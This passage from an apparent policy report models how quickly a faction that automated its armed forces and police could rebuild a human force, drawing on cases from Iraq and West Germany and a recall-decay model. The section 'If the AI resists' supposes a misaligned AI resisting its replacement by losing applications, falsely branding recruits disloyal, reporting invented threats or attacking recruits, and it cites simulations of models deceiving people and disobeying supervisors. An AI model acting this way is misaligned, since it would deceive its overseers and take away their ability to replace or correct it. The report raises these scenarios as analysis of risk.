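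Human control over targeting may weaken before people lose their jobs. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI could select targets faster than people can check them. An officer who approves a long list of targets without time to examine them keeps his job but gets little practice in judgment.

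The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that a Senate committee finished in June. It would require human supervision, a way to stop each system and a fail-safe that allows manual control, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft is not law, and manual control is useful only if someone still knows how to do the job by hand.

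Police software can match faces, read license plates and search large numbers of messages, so a government needs fewer people to watch the population. Officers still make arrests, question suspects and handle informants. But if cameras and phone records make informants seem unnecessary, a government may let their handlers go early, even though the handlers' networks are among the hardest things to rebuild.

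The war in Ukraine may also provide a small example of an army going back from robots to people. Ukrainian officials say they hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses forced Russia to use troops and armored vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The figure is doubtful, since Ukraine's General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. If the account is broadly right, Russia was able to switch back because it still had a large army whose soldiers knew how to carry supplies.

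### Differences that would speed up a return

The table compares a faction that had automated its enforcement with the occupation authorities in Iraq in 2003.

| Difference from Iraq | Effect on a return to people | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change with planned reserves | Faster, if the faction maintains them | Evidence from Germany after 1919 |
| Intact personnel files | Faster | Evidence from Iraq and West Germany |
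| Recorded procedures | Slightly faster | Mostly conjecture |
| AI tutors and simulators | Faster for basic skills | Conjecture |
| No lost war or occupation | Faster | Evidence from Iraq after 2014 |
| Skills that fade before dismissal | Slower | Mixed evidence from pilots and doctors |
| Closed academies | Much slower | Evidence from West Germany on missing age groups; conjecture that academies would close |
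| Weapons and bases not built for people | Slower | Conjecture |
| No foreign army to train recruits | Slower | Evidence that such help mattered; conjecture that it would be missing |
| No military experience in the population | Slower, mainly for sergeants | Some evidence from West Germany |

Bremer's order took effect the day he signed it, whereas automation would probably take years. A faction could use that time to choose its best people and train them for higher posts, as von Seeckt did with Germany's army of 100,000. But each year's cut may look too small to need a plan, and the last officer who has led a battalion without AI may retire before anyone sees the need to replace him.

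A faction that had stayed in power would also know which former enforcers to call, whereas the occupation authorities in Iraq at first did not. Paying them pensions would help keep their addresses up to date but would not keep them fit or willing to serve.

Automated enforcement might leave better records than human enforcement did. Forethought's policy paper notes that AI systems automatically create records that other AI systems can check, and the Senate draft would require armed systems to keep the data and logic they used to choose targets. A new police force could use such records to learn what had happened in a district. Learning how to do the work would be harder, because a detective cannot copy a system that found its suspects by comparing millions of phone calls.

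AI tutors could relieve the shortage of instructors that slows most rebuilding programs. The American engineers who retrained quickly in 1993 had plenty of instructors. An AI tutor could give each recruit individual lessons, and a simulator could let a new staff rehearse dozens of operations.

This would help only so much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will speed up technology far more than human learning or institutions with fixed schedules. A recruit might therefore learn to search a vehicle in a few days, while a future battalion commander would still need years of practice at leading people. And a faction that was giving up its AI out of distrust could hardly let the same AI train the replacements.

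The last advantage is that the faction would not have just lost a war. Iraq's army recovered faster after 2014 than after 2003, partly because it still existed as an institution. An automating faction could keep its ministry and treasury, and it could pension people off gradually without turning hundreds of thousands of armed men against it at once. But it would probably try to bring people back only after something had gone badly wrong, such as an enemy learning to defeat its machines, and by then it might no longer be at peace.

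### Differences that would slow it down

Iraqi captains did their jobs until the invasion, whereas a captain in an automating army might spend his last five years approving software's recommendations, so his skills could begin to fade while he was still serving. Findings from research on pilots and doctors differ on how much skill people lose this way.

The end of recruitment would probably do more harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, even before machines can do the work. They apply the idea to the economy, but it fits armies too. Few ambitious 18-year-olds would choose a career they expected to vanish, and a ministry would have little reason to keep a half-empty academy open.

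The dissolution of Iraq's army left the country with former officers of every age. If a faction closed its academies ten years before it dismissed its last officers, the youngest of them would already be in their early thirties. A recall could not supply the missing younger officers, as West Germany found with its "white" cohorts. The shortage would also last for decades, moving from lieutenants to majors and then to colonels.

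Equipment could also become unsuitable for people. An army without human crews has no reason to buy vehicles with seats or to maintain barracks and kitchens. In Iraq, a shortage of buildings held back the new army in its first year. A government with enough money can replace buildings and equipment faster than it can train officers, provided that factories still make the older kinds of equipment. Using robots shaped like people would largely avoid this problem, because they could use the same vehicles and rifles as human soldiers.

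Most of the countries that rebuilt their forces had outside help. American troops protected Iraq, West Germany and Japan, and American instructors trained their recruits. A faction that had automated its forces might not have such help. Forethought expects military competition to push many countries toward automation, so even a friendly government might have few sergeants to lend.

Finally, the faction would recruit from a population in which few people had served. This matters little for privates, who can learn the basics in weeks. But a country without veterans would have to train its sergeants from the beginning, whereas West Germany could draw them from a large pool of veterans.

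The advantages are greatest at first, when files are up to date and former officers are still young, while most of the obstacles grow every year. A return to human enforcement would therefore probably be easier than Iraq's rebuilding if it came soon after automation, but probably harder if it came a generation later, even in a rich and peaceful country.

### If the AI resists

All of this assumes that the AI lets itself be replaced. A *misaligned* AI system, one that pursues goals its makers or owners did not intend, might not. Forethought's report on coups warns that plotters might unknowingly use such a system and succeed only until it seized power for itself. A faction that discovered the danger in time would need human enforcers more urgently than any other, but it would also have the least chance of raising them because the AI might resist.

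In the historical cases, the new force had some protection while it was weak: American troops, the old army in Iran, or, in Syria, its own years of fighting. Even with American protection, the Iraqi Civil Defense Corps lost a third of its members in two weeks of fighting. If the machines are the state's only effective force and they oppose the change, nobody can protect the recruits. Historical rebuilding times would then understate the difficulty, because the new force could be destroyed in its first month, years before it was fully built.

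The AI might be able to stop the change without violence. If it ran the personnel system, it could lose applications or report that the best recruits were disloyal. If it also ran intelligence, it could keep reporting threats that justified delay, and the faction would have no independent way to check them. By Davidson's reasoning about coups, a minority of the machines might be enough to stop the change if the others did nothing.

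There is limited evidence that a deployed AI system would organize against its own replacement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which AI models deceived people without being told to, and even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. This shows that models can disobey in a simulated crisis, but it is much weaker evidence that a deployed system would organize in this way.

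A faction would also find it hard to tell in advance whether its AI system would resist being replaced, and might find out only when it tried. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but there is no comparably reliable test for whether an AI system will cause harm later.

An AI system secretly loyal to its manufacturer or a foreign government could obstruct recruitment in the same ways. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. That might help here, because one supplier's machines could guard the recruits while the faction withdrew another's, unless both had the same fault or hidden loyalty. A system that broke down would be less dangerous, because it would leave the faction unprotected against its enemies but would not work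 against the recruits.

### Whether a faction would keep human enforcers

A faction that saw these risks could keep a human cadre. The American divisions of 1942 grew from cadres about one-eleventh their full size, so a cadre would cost a small fraction of what a full army does. It could also keep an academy open and a few age groups in training, which would remove the worst obstacles to rebuilding. Rulers are used to keeping one force as insurance against another, and a government whose robots still lose battles has an obvious reason to retain infantry.

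This is a strong objection for the early years of automation. Later, the faction's reasons for automating would also be reasons to get rid of the cadre. Officers who can rebuild an army can also lead a coup, and Maliki sidelined experienced commanders because he feared one. A nervous ruler would be more likely to keep bodyguards and relatives than capable majors. The cost of keeping the cadre might also become harder to justify as robots get cheaper. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced.

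How much a cadre helped would depend on its work. Policing one city without AI, or supplying a brigade through a long exercise every year, would keep handlers, sergeants and staff officers in practice, but only guarding a palace would preserve little of what a wider force needs. To protect recruits from a hostile AI, the cadre would also need weapons, communications and records that the AI could not reach. A ruler who had automated because he feared his own officers would be most reluctant to give them these things.

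## Estimating how the ability to rebuild declines after automation

A faction that had automated its forces and wanted people back could recall the commanders it had dismissed or promote new ones. Recall is much faster, but only while enough former commanders are available. The estimate below is this report's own illustration, not a published finding. It shows how many commanders a faction could still recall in each year after dismissing them all, then adds the time needed to replace the rest.

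### The recall model

Suppose that a faction dismisses 1,000 senior commanders, lieutenant colonels and above, on one day and trains no successors. Their ages are spread evenly from 38 to 52, and the faction will not recall anyone over 57. For the first five years, nobody is too old. After that, one fourteenth of the original group passes the limit each year, and the youngest reach it in year 19. The share still young enough after *t* years is therefore

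A(t) = 1 up to year 5, then (19 − t) / 14, and 0 from year 19

Death, illness, emigration and refusal also remove a constant share *d* of the remaining commanders each year. The recallable share is

S(t) = A(t) × (1 − d)^t

In year 10, for example, 64 percent of the group is young enough, and 43 percent has escaped the other losses if those are 8 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives 28 percent, or 279 people.

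| Years since dismissal | 4% annual loss | 8% annual loss | 20% annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 922 | 846 | 640 |
| 5 | 815 | 659 | 328 |
| 10 | 427 | 279 | 69 |
| 15 | 155 | 82 | 10 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a minimal force needs 200 senior commanders, recall alone stops being enough after about 14 years at the lowest rate of loss, 11.6 years at the middle rate and 6.7 years at the highest.

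### Evidence for the inputs

The starting ages are based on American military careers. An officer commissioned at 22 who takes 16 years to become a battalion commander reaches that post at 38. The 30-year limit on service generally forces officers out in their early fifties, according to testimony from RAND. Generals stay longer, and GAO found that recently retired American generals had reached that rank at 49, on average, and had left at 56.

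The even spread of ages is a simplification, because an army has more lieutenant colonels than colonels. If the number of commanders fell steadily from a peak at age 38 to zero at 52, recall would be enough for 13.6 years at the middle rate of loss, instead of 11.6.

Laws on recall mostly allow people older than 57 to return. The Department of Defense's *Management of Regular and Reserve Retired Military Members* (2016) treats American retirees as a last resort. It allows the services to earmark physically qualified retirees under 60 for posts that must be filled within 30 days of mobilization. Those over 60 would generally go to civilian defense jobs. Britain plans to raise its maximum recall age from 55 to 65, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Major boost to pool of skilled former military personnel*. The House of Commons Library's *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26* (2026) expects the change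 to take effect in spring 2027. *Sticking Power or Plaster?*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, notes that British officers are already liable to recall for life.

An officer who is legally required to return at 64 may still be too old to lead a brigade in the field. West Germany's normal age limits were 45 for battalion commanders and 50 for regimental commanders. The model's limit of 57 is a compromise between the demands of field command and those of headquarters work.

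The annual loss is much harder to estimate. Death accounts for little of it, since fewer than 1 percent of people in rich countries die each year at most of these ages. Losing touch with people may account for more. In November 2026, Britain began contacting its Strategic Reserve, about 95,000 former service members who can be called back in a crisis. The defense ministry lacked current addresses for about 45,000 of them, according to a *Times* report cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Britain seeks to reconnect with 95,000 reservists*. That would mean losing touch with roughly 8 percent a year if the typical member had left eight years earlier, or about 12 percent a year if the typical member had left five years earlier.

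Commanders whose addresses have been lost may still be found, however. Forces News' *MOD works with HMRC to trace veterans* reports that the ministry wrote to 65,000 members and is working with the tax authority to trace people. In *Hurry up and wait*, the retired naval officer Steve Prest partly blames the yearly letter that asks members to confirm their contact details, because it never reaches anyone who has moved. He also expects lapsed security clearances and a housing shortage to slow a recall even after the navy finds the people it wants.

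Evidence on health and willingness to serve comes mainly from wars and their aftermath. Only a third of the former soldiers who had applied to the Bundeswehr by the end of 1956 were still fit to serve. If all of them had been fit in 1945, about 9 percent of those still fit would have become unfit each year, although many had probably been wounded before the war ended. The West German government said that most surviving career soldiers still volunteered, so a long gap does not necessarily destroy willingness. The American reservists of 1991 had to serve, but a faction that could not compel its former commanders to return would have to rely on volunteers.

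Two hundred commanders are enough to lead 160 battalions and 40 brigades. At 600 people per battalion, they would command a force of 96,000, with no senior officers left to staff its headquarters or run its schools. West Germany's screening committee approved 500 people for the rank of colonel and above, including those from the border guard, for armed forces planned at 500,000. That is one for every 1,000 members, not counting the lieutenant colonels who led battalions. So 200 is plausible for a force of about 100,000, but a large country would need several times as many.

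### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, for which recall lasts 11.6 years.

| Assumption | Values tested | Years until recall is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recall age limit | 50 to 65 | 7.0 to 16.2 |
| Share willing to return on the first day | 25% to 100% | 2.7 to 11.6 |
| Annual loss | 20% to 4% | 6.7 to 14.0 |
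| Commanders needed | 400 to 100 | 8.0 to 14.4 |
| Starting ages | 4 years older to 4 years younger | 9.0 to 14.0 |

The age limit makes the biggest difference over these ranges, but a faction can choose that limit, for example by using 60-year-olds in headquarters and keeping younger people for the field. The faction has much less control over willingness to return, which affects both the share prepared to come back on the first day and the annual loss.

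The basic formula assumes that all 1,000 commanders would return if the faction changed its mind the next day, but some would have opposed automation or resented losing their careers. If only half were willing at the start, recall would provide enough commanders for eight years. If fewer than 200 were willing, recall would fail from the first day, even with every commander alive, fit and easy to find. How a faction treats people when it dismisses them could therefore matter more than anything it does ten years later.

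### Promoting new commanders

Once recalling former personnel is no longer enough, the faction has to train new people. Producing a battalion commander takes about 16 years at the ordinary American pace, or seven at the fastest wartime pace. A faction that decided in year 12 to return to human forces would therefore have its first battalion commanders trained from scratch in year 19 at the earliest, or in year 28 at the ordinary pace. If it decided in year 20, it would have them in year 27 at the earliest, or in year 36 at the ordinary pace. Brigade commanders and generals would take even longer.

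A faction that recalls its old commanders in time may still run out of them before their replacements are ready. Suppose nobody serves past 57 and recalled commanders leave only when they reach that age. At the middle rate of loss, the faction could recall 478 people in year 7, but only 199 of them would still be young enough to serve seven years later. So even with wartime promotion, it would have to start rebuilding by about year 7 to keep roughly 200 commanders throughout. With ordinary promotion, it would have to start within two months of dismissing its old commanders. It could relax the age limit for people already serving, as many armies would, but then it would depend on commanders in their sixties.

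Lowering standards would help less than it might seem to. The Los Angeles Times article *Army's Rising Promotion Rate Called Ominous* (2006) reports that the US Army promoted 97 percent of eligible captains to major in 2005, up from the usual 70 to 80 percent, and 86 percent of eligible majors to lieutenant colonel, up from 65 to 75 percent. Some in the army worried that this was lowering the quality of its officers.

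Suppose a faction wants 200 lieutenant colonels after 16 years and loses 8 percent of its officers each year, not counting those it declines to promote. It would need to commission about 1,450 lieutenants at the midpoints of the usual promotion rates, or about 910 at the 2005 rates. The higher 2005 rates reduce the number of lieutenants needed by more than a third, but the faction would still have to wait 16 years.

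### Informants and ordinary soldiers

Some parts of a security force disappear sooner than its commanders, and some are easier to replace. The following table compares commanders with informant networks and basic soldiers. No study measures how quickly informant networks decay, so the table uses two rates from civilian organizations, a fast one from the Mississippi ambulance companies and a slow one from Lockheed's airliner factory.

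| Part of the force | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior commanders, 8% annual loss | 92% | 66% | 28% | Recall, then 7 to 16 years of promotion |
| Informant networks, fast rate | 24% | under 0.1% | none | One informant at a time, with no measured time |
| Informant networks, slow rate | 61% | 9% | 1% | The same |
| Basic soldiers | Not a limit | Not a limit | Not a limit | Weeks or months of training |

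The two rates give very different results after one year but similar ones after five. Unless informant networks last much longer than knowledge in an airliner factory, a secret police force would have lost most of what its handlers knew while two thirds of the army's senior commanders could still return. A faction might therefore field a conventional army in year 5 but not know whom to arrest. A few informants might last longer than either estimate suggests, especially those with personal ties to a handler who stayed in the country.

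Basic soldiers have no decay rate in the table because a country with enough young people can always train more. Soldiers would be in short supply only if young people refused to join or the faction had too few sergeants to teach them.

### Keeping a cadre

In the original model, the supply of former commanders runs out in year 19 because the faction trains nobody new. Ordinary armies avoid this because people leave them every year. According to the parliamentary debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 32*, around 17,000 people leave Britain's regular and reserve forces annually, and the vast majority will now have some liability for recall. That is more than a sixth of the present Strategic Reserve each year.

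A faction could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it keeps one in eleven of its 1,000 commanders, the proportion of experienced people in an American division of 1942, and dismisses the other 909. The 91 who stay serve until they are 52, and newly promoted 38-year-olds replace them as they leave. Six or seven retire each year and can be recalled until they are 57. If 8 percent of the retired and dismissed are lost each year, the faction eventually has a permanent supply of about 118 commanders, 91 in post and 27 recently retired.

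| Years since the dismissals | No cadre | Cadre of 91 | Cadre of 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 659 | 717 | 757 |
| 10 | 279 | 371 | 436 |
| 15 | 82 | 192 | 269 |
| 20 | 0 | 118 | 200 |

The smaller cadre extends the period in which recalling former officers is enough by about three years, to 14.7 years. With the larger cadre, which is between a sixth and a seventh of the original corps, recall is always enough. Even the smaller cadre would leave people able to train and supervise new officers in year 20, which the original plan would not.

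The cadre preserves the ability to rebuild mainly because the faction keeps recruiting. If the faction kept the same 91 people but took in no successors, all of them would pass the age of 57 by year 19, just like those it had dismissed. To produce six or seven new commanders a year, it would also need lieutenants, captains and majors in training, along with enough troops for them to lead. A cadre of 155 senior commanders therefore requires a much larger organization beneath it. The American armed forces as a whole had one officer for every 4.4 enlisted members in 2024, according to Military OneSource's *2024 Demographics Profile*.

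Nataraj and colleagues advise the US Army to keep people whose skills take a long time to learn, to study cadre formations before it needs them, and to decide on expansion as soon as a war begins. An automating faction would have even more reason to decide early, because its supply of old commanders would shrink while it waited.

### Checking the model against Iraq and West Germany

The model estimates that 640 to 922 of every 1,000 senior commanders were still available in 2005, two years after Iraq's army was dissolved. This implies that recalling former officers should have worked, and it did, since they filled most of the new army's senior posts. But this is a weak test of the model, which would have predicted enough commanders after two years even if 55 percent had become unavailable each year.

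At the middle rate of loss, 716 of every 1,000 former officers would still have been available in June 2007, when Dempsey warned that the pool of qualified officers was thinning. Violence, exile and political exclusion may have made the real loss faster. The new army had also already recalled many of the best candidates, and the formula does not count their return to service as a loss from the pool. Nobody recorded how many former officers were still available, so Iraq cannot show which rate of loss is right.

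West Germany is a harder test. When its first volunteers enlisted in late 1955, about ten and a half years after the surrender, 253 of every 1,000 commanders remain in the model at the middle rate and 58 at the highest. By the end of 1956, the figures are about 200 and 40. West German recruiters judged 18,770 applicants suitable, or about 38 for every 1,000 of the roughly 500,000 officers the Wehrmacht had in 1944.

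The middle rate is therefore about five times too optimistic for West Germany, while the 20 percent rate comes very close. The close match is partly luck, because many wartime officers were younger than the model's commanders, some of the losses happened before the surrender, and others resulted from the division of Germany and recruiters' strict selection. A faction that stayed in power and paid good pensions might lose people more slowly, but there is no historical case to check this against.

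West Germany's recall succeeded anyway because the Wehrmacht had about 45 officers for each of the 11,000 places open to them in the new force. The model has five former commanders for each post. If both groups lost 20 percent of their members a year and age did not matter, the West German surplus would last about 17 years and the model's would last seven. The size of the old officer corps relative to the new one can therefore matter as much as the rate of loss. An army that had already shrunk through automation before its final dismissals would start with a much smaller surplus.

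### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out younger officers. The average American officer was 34 in 2024, according to Military OneSource, and a dismissed 34-year-old major could return ten years later to command a battalion, as wartime captains did in West Germany. A country that dismissed a whole officer corps would therefore have more candidates than calculated, though it would have few younger officers to recall if it had closed its academies years earlier.

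The calculation also treats everyone who returns as equally useful. A commander recalled in year 10 has been out of practice for at least a decade, and for longer if software was making his decisions before he left, so his loss of skill should be counted from the last time he did the job himself. The formula does not allow for sudden changes either. An invasion might persuade thousands of former officers to return in a week, and a massacre by the faction's machines might persuade them to leave the country.

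The model's most important omission is whether the automated force would permit a return to human enforcers. The model measures only technical ability, meaning how many suitable people exist and how long it takes to train more. A faction might have 659 former commanders in year 5 and still be unable to assemble them if its machines opposed the change. There is no sound basis for quantifying that risk, so the years in these tables apply only to a faction whose machines would let it rebuild.
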